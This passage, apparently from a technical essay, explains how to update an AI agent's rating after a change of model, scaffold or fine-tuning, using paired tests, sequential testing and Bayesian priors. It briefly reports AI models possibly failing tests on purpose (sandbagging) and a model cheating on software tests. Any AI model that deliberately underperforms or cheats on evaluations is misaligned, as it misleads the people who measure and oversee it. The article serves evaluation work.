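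Training on 80 of the tasks raised the scores of two open models on the other 20. The score of the model with 4 billion parameters rose from 0.01 to 0.13 with one training method and 0.11 with another. The score of the model with 32 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.12 and 0.14 with the same two methods.

If we treat these scores as pass rates, the gains are roughly 260 to 470 rating points. But the models started close to zero, where a small difference in score changes the rating a lot. The smaller model's starting score of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 before rounding, and that alone means its larger gain could be anywhere from about 400 to 590 points. A model that already does the work fairly well has less to learn, so a rater should expect a much smaller gain. Even after training, both models scored far below the strongest commercial models, which scored above 0.5 on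 the full benchmark.

The 20 test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the models' other abilities changed. An agent fine-tuned on spreadsheets might get better or worse at writing code. If most of the agent's rated matches involve code, the rater should raise its rating deviation but has no good reason to raise the rating itself.

Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on transcripts from a single scaffold lost as much as 29 percentage points when moved to a different one, while the original models varied far less. For a model that started at 50%, that loss would be about 230 rating points. The evidence that switching between good scaffolds makes little difference comes mainly from general-purpose models, so it may not apply to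 a model that a company has trained for its own agent.

The four fine-tuned versions of Mistral on Chatbot Arena in 2023 had ratings within 38 points of each other. But their developers had chosen to release these models, so failed attempts at fine-tuning would not have appeared.

### Replacing the model

Measuring the effect of a new model requires keeping the scaffold the same. Lau and colleagues tested nine models in OpenCode on their banking tasks. GPT-5.4 outscored GPT-5.2 on 70% of the tasks, equivalent to a rating difference of about 147 points if each task counts as a match. But Claude Opus 4.6 showed no major gain over Claude Opus 4.5. Both Opus models tended to type fixed numbers into spreadsheets where bankers require formulas, which lowered their scores on many tasks.

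Liu and Han report results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its official replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in three scaffolds. Both models attempted the 45 hard tasks, and the table gives the average number passed.

| Scaffold | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Change in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 22 | 23.5 | +23 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 20.5 | −23 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27 | +125 |

The first two changes are well within the noise, since two runs of the same system would typically differ by two or three tasks. The gain in OpenCode is too large to be noise. Upgrading the model would have brought a big improvement for a developer using OpenCode, but might have made no noticeable difference in either of the other scaffolds. A public benchmark score for a new model is therefore less useful to a rater if it comes from a different scaffold.

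Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 made little difference on the same tasks. In Claude Code, the older model passed an average of 35.3 tasks over three runs and the newer one 36.3, a difference of about 24 rating points that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B, which is newer but smaller than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat it on the larger set of tasks by about 77 points in Claude Code, 74 in mini-SWE-agent and 28 in OpenCode.

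All of these coding results use SWE-bench Verified. According to Dan and colleagues, frontier systems had largely saturated it, and it became difficult to rule out that models had seen the answers in training. Such contamination is a bigger problem for comparing models than for comparing scaffolds. A newer model may have memorised more of the fixes than its predecessor, which would exaggerate its improvement, but changing the scaffold doesn't change which fixes a model has memorised.

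The original SWE-bench Pro had other flaws. Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of its 731 tasks, often because the tests checked for requirements that were missing from the instructions. A gain on the old version may partly reflect better guesses about those requirements. The repaired version is more trustworthy, but the best systems now solve over 99% of it, so it can no longer reliably distinguish between them.

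A replacement model may be less capable than the original, as when a company switches to a cheaper model or a relay substitutes one without saying so. In mini-SWE-agent, pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro V2 ranged from 87.2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 97.5% for Kimi K3, a difference of about 300 rating points. Switching between models of similar capability makes much less difference. The six leading models on Morph's leaderboard were only 4.9 percentage points apart in the SEAL scaffold, or about 35 rating points.

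To estimate the typical effect of an upgrade, we can combine the results for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek and Qwen with two changes on Chatbot Arena in 2023, when GPT-4 fell by 49 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo rose by 6. If we average the DeepSeek and Qwen results over the three scaffolds, the six changes have a mean of +38 points and a standard deviation of 65. These are very different kinds of measurement, and the fall in GPT-4's rating may not have been real. The mean is also uncertain by about 27 points, so a rater could reasonably use +40 with a spread of 75, which would make a jump of 150 points possible but unusual.

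### Typical sizes

The table gives a starting estimate for each kind of change, for an agent rated on tasks similar to those in the studies. "Expected change" is the best single guess and "spread" is the standard deviation around it, both in rating points. Where the expected change is zero, the spread is the J used to raise the rating deviation. Only the row on switching between well-developed scaffolds rests mainly on repeated measurements of many systems. The other rows are judgements, and a rater who has records of past changes to the same agent should use those records instead.

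| Kind of change | Expected change | Spread | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release of the same scaffold | 0 | 20 | Judgement; 35 releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain |
| Switch between well-developed scaffolds | 0 | 45 | Measured on coding tasks; single models moved by up to about 125 points |
| Repair of a bare or badly connected scaffold, or a missing tool added | +100 | 100 | Judgement; reported gains run from about 60 to over 400 points |
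| Instructions rewritten once by the agent, without checks | −50 | 40 | Judgement on size; one study in which six models lost 7.1 percentage points on average |
| Instructions rewritten 30 times by the agent, without checks | −100 | 50 | Judgement on size; the same study, in which all six models got worse |
| Fine-tuning, rated on the tasks it targets | +100 | 100 | Judgement; one study of two weak models, with gains of about 260 to 470 points |
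| Fine-tuning, rated on other tasks | 0 | 75 | Judgement; thin evidence even on the direction |
| Fine-tuned model moved to a different scaffold | −75 | 100 | Judgement; losses of up to 29 percentage points |
| Newer model from the same developer | +40 | 75 | Judgement from six comparisons, from −49 to +147 points |
| Model of similar standing from another developer | 0 | 50 | Judgement; six leading models were within about 35 points in one scaffold |
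| Switch to a much cheaper model | −150 | 100 | Judgement; models in one scaffold were up to about 300 points apart |

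## Testing the changed system

The starting estimates in the table above have spreads of up to 100 points, so a rater who wants a precise rating has to test the changed system. The agent's regular rated matches are usually too slow for this. In a separate test the rater can also choose the tasks, the opponents and the number of runs.

### Model or system

The rater should first decide what to estimate. A company that has replaced the model in its coding agent wants to know how good the agent is now, so it needs to test the new model only in the agent's own scaffold, with the tools and budgets that customers get. Somebody who wants to know whether the model itself is better, perhaps because other products will use it, needs to test it in several scaffolds. DeepSeek's update, for example, brought a clear gain in only one of three scaffolds.

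*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how much this choice matters, using almost 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks. It calculates a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between whatever is being ranked. For complete systems, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. For models it was between 0.148 and 0.841. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

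V(m) / (V(m) + V(mt)/t + V(ms)/s + V(r)/(ts)).

Here V(m) is the variance in the models' lasting ability, V(mt) and V(ms) are the variance from models suiting particular tasks and particular scaffolds, respectively, and V(r) is the remaining variance. Adding tasks does not reduce V(ms)/s. On OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

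Testing in more scaffolds does reduce that term. With many tasks, the formula implies a reliability of about 0.26 for two scaffolds and about 0.64 for ten on OnlineMind2Web, where agreement between scaffolds was only 0.151. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agreement was 0.852, two scaffolds give about 0.92. These figures are rough guides because most of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

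### Running both versions on the same tasks

The rater should then run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare them task by task. Suppose the old version passes 50% of 200 tasks and the new version passes 56%. If each version had attempted its own random set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.56 × 0.44/200) = 0.050,

or 5 percentage points. The 6-point gain would be only 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

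If both versions attempt the same 200 tasks, the tasks that both pass or both fail cancel out. Suppose only the new version solves 12% of the tasks and only the old version solves 6%. The standard error is then

√((0.12 + 0.06 − 0.06²)/200) = 0.030,

where the 0.06 inside the square is the difference between the two scores. The gain is now 2.0 standard errors. Separate sets would need about 560 tasks each to measure it as precisely. But the result is still borderline. An exact test on the 36 tasks where the versions disagreed, which split 24 to 12, gives a p-value of 6.5%.

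Pairing helps because similar systems tend to find the same tasks hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. In our example, this rule gives a standard error of 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3 we calculated. Two versions of one agent may well agree more often than two unrelated models.

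Running each task several times and averaging the results also makes a score less noisy. Scores vary partly because the system may answer the same task differently each time, and partly because a different set of tasks would have produced a different score. Averaging reduces only the first kind of noise, but Wang found that this is usually the larger kind in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

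Repeated runs bring diminishing returns. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where task difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per task reduce the variance of a score by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between tasks.

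Runs of the same task are not independent, so the rater should average each task's runs first and calculate the standard error from those averages. Related tasks may not be independent either. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if all questions were independent.

If the old version is no longer available, its stored results for each task can be used instead, as long as the tasks, grader and tools have not changed since. A stored average score is much less useful because it doesn't allow the two versions' results to be paired by task.

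### How many games or tasks

Before starting, the rater should check that the test is large enough to detect the change that matters. The usual standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For games between the old and new versions, without ties, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²,

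where p is the new version's expected score. A 35-point rating gain corresponds to p = 0.55, which gives about 780 games. A gain half as large needs about four times as many. At five tasks a week, 780 games would take three years.

Playing the two versions against each other takes far fewer games than rating each against outside opponents. Detecting the same 35-point gain against outside opponents would take about 1,560 games per version, or 3,120 in total, even if the opponents' ratings were known exactly.

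For paired tasks, we replace 0.25 with the variance of the difference on one task and p − 0.5 with the gain in pass rate. In the 200-task example, the variance is 0.176 and the gain is 0.06, so the rater needs about 385 tasks for 80% power. With 200 tasks, the power is only about 50%. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

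### Stopping early

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that an ordinary significance test is valid only if the number of results doesn't depend on what the results are. A rater who stops after 200 games because they see a clear lead breaks this condition. If the rater checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first "significant" result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

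The *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, allows a check after every game. The rater chooses two hypotheses, for example that the new version is no better and that it is 35 points better. As in CUSUM, each game adds ln(P₁/P₀) to a running total, with P₁ now calculated for a 35-point gain. But the SPRT never resets the total to zero, and it stops at either of two thresholds:

upper = ln((1 − β)/α), lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

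α is the chance of accepting a gain that doesn't exist, and β is the chance of missing a real one. A fixed test at 5% significance splits that 5% between false gains and false losses, so the matching values are α = 0.025 and β = 0.2. With these values, the test stops when its running total rises to +3.47 or falls to −1.58. A win adds 0.096 to the total and a loss subtracts 0.106.

The table compares this test with one that uses a fixed number of games. I used the approximate formulas for average length, which ignore the small overshoot when the total crosses a threshold.

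| Gain to detect | Fixed number of games | SPRT average if the gain is real | SPRT average if there is no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,370 | 1,480 | 880 |
| 35 | 780 | 490 | 290 |
| 75 | 170 | 110 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The saving is greater when the change is larger than expected. If the rater sets up the test for a gain of 35 points and the true gain is 100, the test takes about 150 games on average. *SPRT questions*, a discussion among chess programmers, explains that the test takes longest on average when the true gain is about halfway between the two hypotheses. With a true gain of 17.5 points, it takes about 540 games on average, and a single run can take much longer.

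### Fishtest

Chess-engine developers have used the SPRT for years. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is tested on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed engine against the current one. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change normally has to pass twice, first in games with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, then in games six times as long. The short games screen out bad ideas quickly, and the long ones check that the engine still improves when it has more time to think. A rater could similarly use short tasks before longer ones.

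Stockfish's developers test for tiny gains. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists hypotheses of 0 and 2 points for short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones. To remove code, developers only need to show that the engine has not become noticeably worse, so they use hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25. One such removal took 38,008 short games and 91,232 long ones to pass.

Fishtest also uses a form of pairing. An opening may favour one side, so the two engines play it twice, switching colours. The test treats the two games as one result with five possible scores, which saves a lot of computing time, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*. From the published counts for the 38,008 short games, we estimate that the variance of a pair's total score was about 46% of what two independent games would have given, so a test that ignored the pairs would have needed more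 than twice as many games.

People who rate AI agents can use this method but should choose different bounds. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, wrote in the forum thread *sprt and margin of error* that Fishtest's settings suit small improvements and that someone expecting a change of 60 or 70 points would probably pick different ones. An agent's rating may well move by that much after a change.

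A rater also needs to know the size of the change, which an SPRT that stops early tends to exaggerate. In the 35-point test, any run that reaches the upper threshold after 150 games must have a win rate of about 64%, which corresponds to a 100-point gain. A new version that was really 35 points better could reach the threshold that early by luck. Fishtest therefore uses a special formula to estimate gains from finished tests. A simpler solution is to use the SPRT only to decide whether to adopt a change, then measure its size in a fixed number of new games.

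A rater comparing several systems may want to stop testing some before others. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) gives a method that keeps the chance of any wrong statement about the ranking below a chosen limit, whatever rule the rater uses to drop systems.

### Anchors

Comparing the two versions measures only the difference between them. The rater can add that difference to the old version's rating to put the new version on the old scale, but any error in the old rating carries over. The rater can also test the new version against *anchors*, which are unchanged opponents or tasks with well-established ratings. Stockfish's developers warn that Elo ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and anchors keep part of the pool the same.

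Using several anchors reduces the error in the new version's rating. Suppose the new version plays 200 games in total against evenly matched anchors, each with a rating deviation of 20 points. The games alone give a standard error of about 25 points. With a single anchor, the total error is about 32 points and can never fall below 20, however many games the new version plays. With four anchors whose errors are independent, the total error is about 26 points.

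A good anchor has fixed weights and a pinned scaffold, and is about as strong as the new version. The anchors should play each other again occasionally. If their results no longer fit their ratings, either the tasks or at least one anchor has changed.

### Choosing tasks near the system's level

A task that is far too easy or too hard for the system gives little information about its ability, just as a badly matched opponent gives little information about a player's. A task rated 400 points above or below the system gives about a third as much information as one at the system's level, and a task 800 points away gives about a twenty-fifth as much.

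*Adaptive testing* chooses tasks during the test. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a basic version in which the program estimates the system's ability, picks the most informative remaining task, updates the estimate and repeats until the standard error is small enough. After a structural change, the rater could start from the old rating plus the expected change.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which adaptive selection reduced the number of test items by up to 90%. However, most adaptive selection methods need tasks whose difficulty is already known from earlier systems, and a company may not have that information for its own tasks.

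A 90% saving is also a best case. Even if every task is perfectly matched to the system, 50 tasks leave a standard error of 49 points, the same as 50 games between evenly matched players. Adaptive testing saves a lot when most of the original tasks are far too easy or too hard, but little when they were already near the right level and the rater is looking for a 20-point change. Wang adds that no small set of questions gives a reliable signal when answers vary a lot between runs.

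Old difficulty ratings may also no longer apply. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* puts the probability at 84% that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they help solve. A new browser, for example, might make web tasks much easier but leave coding tasks as hard as before. An adaptive test that relied on the old ratings could then give a wrong answer. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that an adaptive subset may no longer represent the full benchmark. The rater should therefore include some randomly chosen tasks of each kind and run every selected task on both versions to keep the benefit of pairing.

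Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks can also save money. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that running 14 tasks from each of its nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and would rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. This estimate is for ranking models across many kinds of work, so someone rating a coding agent still needs mostly coding tasks.

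### Errors that look like a change

A faulty grader can make a system's score rise or fall even when its ability hasn't changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records and submit them with a short report. The grader checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the right answer. It gave a correct set of records and an invented set the same score, 0.987. When the records were correct but the report contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398. A new version that only wrote its report differently could therefore appear to have lost much of its ability.

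Raters can catch grading errors by grading a few submissions whose quality they already know: one correct, one empty, and one made up but well formatted. The official grader of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, passed a similar check, giving full marks to a correct run and zero to runs with a wrong answer or a corrupted database entry.

Token budgets can also distort a comparison. One task in the trade benchmark required the agent to write out 750 rows in a single submission. That exceeded the output limits, so every model scored badly regardless of ability, and the researchers excluded the task. If the new version writes longer answers than the old one, it may fail because of a limit that didn't affect the old one. The rater should record how many runs hit a limit and repeat those runs with a higher one. If customers will face the same limit, however, the deployed system's rating should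 include those failures.

With too few trials, chance differences look like real ones. The 0.267 shift in GPT-4o's τ-bench score between scaffolds, mentioned earlier, was a difference of only four tasks out of 15. With one run per task, the noise was about as large. GPT-4o solved one task in the trade benchmark 14 times in 30 runs. A rater who tried that task three times would have had a 15% chance of seeing only failures.

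Evaluators can check their comparison method by running the unchanged old version twice and analysing the two sets of results as if they came from different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind. If statistically significant differences appear much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small or something else in the test is varying. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

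### Weak elicitation and upper bounds

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a system to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, practice examples and enough time. A new model often runs at first with prompts tuned for its predecessor, so a test may understate the improvement. If the rater wants to compare the models, both should get the same amount of tuning, on tasks outside the test. If the company will ship the new model with the old prompts, the rater should test it with them.

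Poor elicitation can greatly lower a model's measured capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. The rise from 5% to 71% equals about 670 rating points, far more than the usual gap between two good scaffolds.

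Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that the model can do it. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or some fine-tuning, and no known method shows that the testers have found the best setup. They add that a model might recognise a test and fail on purpose.

Failed tests let us set an upper limit on a system's pass rate, which we need in order to rate it. If an agent fails all of 100 randomly chosen tasks, we can be 95% confident that the same agent, with the same settings, would pass fewer than 3% of similar tasks, provided it isn't deliberately underperforming. The same model may do far better with a rebuilt scaffold, so this limit applies only to the system tested.

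## Combining the old rating with new measurements

After a test, a rater has the old rating and the new results. The rater may also have an *external measurement*, evidence from outside the rated matches, such as the new model's benchmark scores. Keeping the old record, carrying over part of it and discarding it are all weighted averages, in which the old record has a large weight, a small weight or none.

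### Precision weighting

Suppose a coding agent has a rating of 1500 with a deviation of 25 when its developer replaces the model. The new model's benchmark scores predict a rating of 1620 with a deviation of 60. The agent then plays 100 games against evenly matched opponents, and the results give an estimate of 1640. One such game measures the rating with a deviation of 347 points, so 100 games measure it with a deviation of about 35.

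The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the square of its deviation. To combine independent estimates R₁, R₂, … with deviations σ₁, σ₂, …, the rater weights each one by its precision:

combined rating = Σ(R(i)/σ(i)²) / Σ(1/σ(i)²)

combined deviation = 1 / √Σ(1/σ(i)²).

If the errors are independent and average zero, no other weighted average has a smaller variance.

The formula gives 1555 ± 19 for the three estimates as they stand. This is far below both new measurements because the old rating gets 59% of the weight. The old rating's deviation of 25 is too small here, since it describes how well the rater knew the old agent. As in Glicko, the rater has to widen the deviation when the system changes.

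Here we assume changes of this kind have a spread of 80 points, which is close to the earlier estimate for a newer model from the same developer. The old rating's deviation then becomes √(25² + 80²), or about 84. Combining the old rating with the benchmark prediction now gives 1579 ± 49, and adding the 100 games gives 1620 ± 28.

We can also express the old record's weight as a number of even games. It is equivalent to (347/25)², or about 193, games with a deviation of 25, and to about 17 with a deviation of 84. The table shows how the final answer depends on the assumed spread.

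| Assumed spread of the change | Old record's worth in even games | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep the old record) | 193 | 1555 ± 19 |
| 20 | 118 | 1572 ± 22 |
| 45 | 46 | 1601 ± 26 |
| 80 | 17 | 1620 ± 28 |
| 150 | 5 | 1630 ± 29 |
| Unlimited (reset) | 0 | 1635 ± 30 |

The example assumes that the change is as likely to hurt as to help. A rater who expects a gain of 40 points should add it to the old rating before averaging. Here that raises the combined rating by less than 5 points, because the old rating has only 11% of the weight after its uncertainty is widened.

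### The power prior

Medical statisticians face this problem when a new clinical trial needs a control group and earlier trials have already given hundreds of similar patients the same control treatment. Stuart Pocock's *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (1976) allows for an unknown bias between the old and new control groups by adding the variance of that bias to the variance of the old result, which is the same as widening an old rating.

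Pocock also set conditions for using data from earlier patients at all. Among other things, those patients must have received the same standard treatment, and doctors must have judged their outcomes in the same way. For a rater, the second condition means that the tasks and the grader should not have changed when the agent did.

Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed another way of discounting old data in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000). It works on the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed results for each possible value of the rating. The *power prior* raises the likelihood of the old results to a power a between 0 and 1:

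prior(R) ∝ L(old results given R)^a × initial prior(R).

The old results count in full when the exponent a is 1 and not at all when it is 0. The likelihood of independent games is the product of their probabilities, so when a = 0.1, ten old games carry as much evidence as one new game.

If the likelihood is a normal curve with deviation σ, raising it to the power a gives a normal curve with deviation σ/√a. Provided the initial prior is flat, this matches the widened rating when

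a = σ² / (σ² + J²),

where J is the spread of the change. For the coding agent, a is 625/7,025, or about 0.089, which again reduces 193 games to 17.

The two methods give different results if the rater keeps a fixed while the old record grows. An old rating with a deviation of 10 is worth about 1,200 games, and it would count as 107 games if a stayed at 0.089. Widening by 80 points limits the old record to about 19 games, however long it is. Widening is more sensible here, because testing the old system, however much, cannot show how much the new model changed it. A rater who uses a power prior should therefore recalculate a for each record.

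The power prior is convenient for refitting a whole Bradley–Terry record because the rater only needs to give the old games a smaller weight. In the earlier example with 10,000 old games and 1,000 new ones, the ordinary fit gave 1213 when the true rating was 1350. A spread of 80 makes the 10,000 old games count as about 19, so each gets a weight of 0.0019. With those weights, the fit gives about 1347.

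Clinical trials have discounted earlier results on this scale. Baeten and colleagues (2013) tested the drug secukinumab against ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. They gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only six, because they also used placebo results from eight earlier trials. Those trials had more than 500 placebo patients, but their results counted as only about 43 patients because the trials differed from one another.

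### Robust mixture priors

A fixed spread treats every change the same way, whether or not the new results agree with the old record. *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) instead uses a prior that mixes an informative part, based on the historical data, with a vague part that allows for a wide range of values. If the new results conflict with the old ones, the weight moves to the vague part.

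For the coding agent, one part of the mixture could represent "unchanged" with a rating of 1500 ± 25, and the other "changed" with 1500 ± 200. If w is the starting weight on "unchanged", its weight after the test is

w' = w f₀ / (w f₀ + (1 − w) f₁),

where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities that the two parts assigned to the observed result. For a result with a deviation of 35, these come from normal curves centred on 1500 with deviations of √(25² + 35²), or 43, and √(200² + 35²), or 203.

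If the rater starts from even odds, a result of 1640 ± 35 would be more than three standard deviations from the value expected under "unchanged", so the weight on "unchanged" would fall to about 3%. The combined estimate would be 1633 ± 37, almost the same as if the rater had discarded the old rating. A result of 1520 ± 35 would raise the weight to about 81% and give a combined estimate of 1509 ± 24. With a fixed spread of 80, the combined estimates would be 1619 ± 32 and 1517 ± 32.

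The mixture is least helpful for results in between. A result of 1578 ± 35 leaves two equally likely explanations that imply different ratings, and the rater needs more games to decide between them. The combined estimate is about 1551 ± 37, slightly less certain than the test result alone.

The vague part also needs a realistic deviation. Raising it from 200 to 1,000 would leave more weight on the old rating, because the vague part would then assign very little probability to any particular result. After the result of 1640, the weight on "unchanged" would fall only to about 11%. The starting odds matter too. With the deviation of 200, a rater who was 90% sure that nothing had changed would still put 21% on "unchanged" after that result.

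A mixture suits an unexplained update to an endpoint, because the update may well have no effect on ability. When a developer replaces the model outright, some change is almost certain, so a fixed spread fits better.

### From benchmark scores to a rating

The example assumed a benchmark prediction of 1620 ± 60. To calculate such a prediction, the rater first has to summarise scores from benchmarks that differ in difficulty, and most models have results on only some of those benchmarks.

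Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(b)(C(m) − D(b)))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each benchmark acting as an opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

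They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. As with ratings, adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them work, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

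The rater then has to convert capability into a rating. This takes a set of systems that have both a capability score and a rating in the same pool. A straight line through those n systems gives the predicted rating for the new one, and its deviation is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (C − C̄)² / Σ(C(i) − C̄)²).

Here s is the typical distance of the known ratings from the line, and C̄ is the average capability of the n systems. If 14 systems lie about 55 points from the line and the new system is 1.3 standard deviations more capable than their average, the deviation is 60, as in the example. If the new system were three standard deviations above the average, it would be 72. The formula also assumes the line stays straight beyond the known systems, and this assumption is often the bigger risk.

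Ho and colleagues tested a similar conversion, from capability to METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the test set (an R² of 0.85). When they used scores from a single benchmark instead, the median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Scores on SWE-bench Verified predicted the time horizon worse than guessing the same value for every model would have, even though both measure software work.

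A single capability score can fail to show that a model is unusually strong or weak at particular tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photo was taken. A rater assessing a coding agent should therefore use benchmarks that resemble the agent's rated tasks, if enough systems have scores on them.

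The scores may also come from systems unlike the one being rated. Much of the data Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources came from tests that used different scaffolds for different models. They left out agent scaffolds built for a single benchmark because these could make a model look more capable than it is. Their capability scores therefore describe models under typical test conditions, not in a company's own scaffold.

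A conversion also works for only one pair of scales. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks from METR's, estimates a time horizon of 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that revising METR's own tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although neither model had changed. When a revision changes the scale like this, the rater has to fit the line again.

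### Predicting METR's results in advance

A forecaster tested this approach on models that METR had not yet reported on and posted the results online in February 2026. The forecaster added newer benchmarks to Epoch's method, for a total of ten, and fitted a line to eight models with known time horizons. The line gave Claude Opus 4.6 a much longer time horizon than GPT-5.3-Codex, mostly because of one outstanding score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published only their best scores and settled on estimates of 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

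METR published its results on 20 February. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded time horizons of 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 hours for Codex, so the forecast was 40% too low for Opus and 27% too high for Codex. The forecast also did not predict the main result, that Opus's time horizon was more than twice that of Codex.

In March METR corrected an error in its statistical model. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists the corrected time horizons as 12.0 and 5.8 hours. But the February values are the fairer comparison because the forecaster had fitted the line to uncorrected data.

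To compare these errors with the deviation of 60, we need to convert them into rating points. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance that a model with time horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Doubling h multiplies the odds of success by 2^β, which adds about 120β rating points. METR reports the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time), and β equals ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. The corrected values in Donahue's table imply that a doubling adds about 72 points for Opus and 90 for Codex. The forecast was therefore about 53 points too low for Opus and 31 too high for Codex, which is consistent with a deviation of 60.

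Part of the error may come from the measured outcome. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), a range of more than 260 rating points on the same conversion. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the corrected time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is below the February forecast.

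The forecast was also fragile. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, the forecaster refitted the model, and the new scores changed the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-Bench Pro. This moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus, although neither had any new results. METR's measurements then showed Opus far ahead.

Two later predictions were of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. Donahue fitted a line to 14 models released since OpenAI's o1 and predicted about 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* also fitted a line, using a capability index that Anthropic had published as a chart, and predicted 40.3 hours. Both lines closely fitted the known models (R² of 0.977 and above 0.99, respectively).

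METR's result was "at least 16 hours", so it doesn't show which prediction was closer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

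Donahue also fitted different curves to all 19 models with known time horizons. A straight line predicted 15.9 hours for Mythos, a quadratic curve 27.1 and a cubic curve 7.7, although the cubic had the highest R². At 72 points per doubling, the cubic and quadratic predictions are about 130 points apart. A deviation of 60 is therefore reasonable for a system within the range of the known ones, but too small for a new model well above that range. The rater can fit several curves and add the spread of their predictions to the deviation.

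### Quarterbacks and squads

Sports forecasters have long adjusted team ratings for changes of personnel. The website FiveThirtyEight kept Elo ratings for American football teams and later added an adjustment for the quarterback, the player who directs the attack. It gave each quarterback a rating for recent passing and running, and it kept a running average of the quarterback performances for each team. Before a game, it changed the team's rating by

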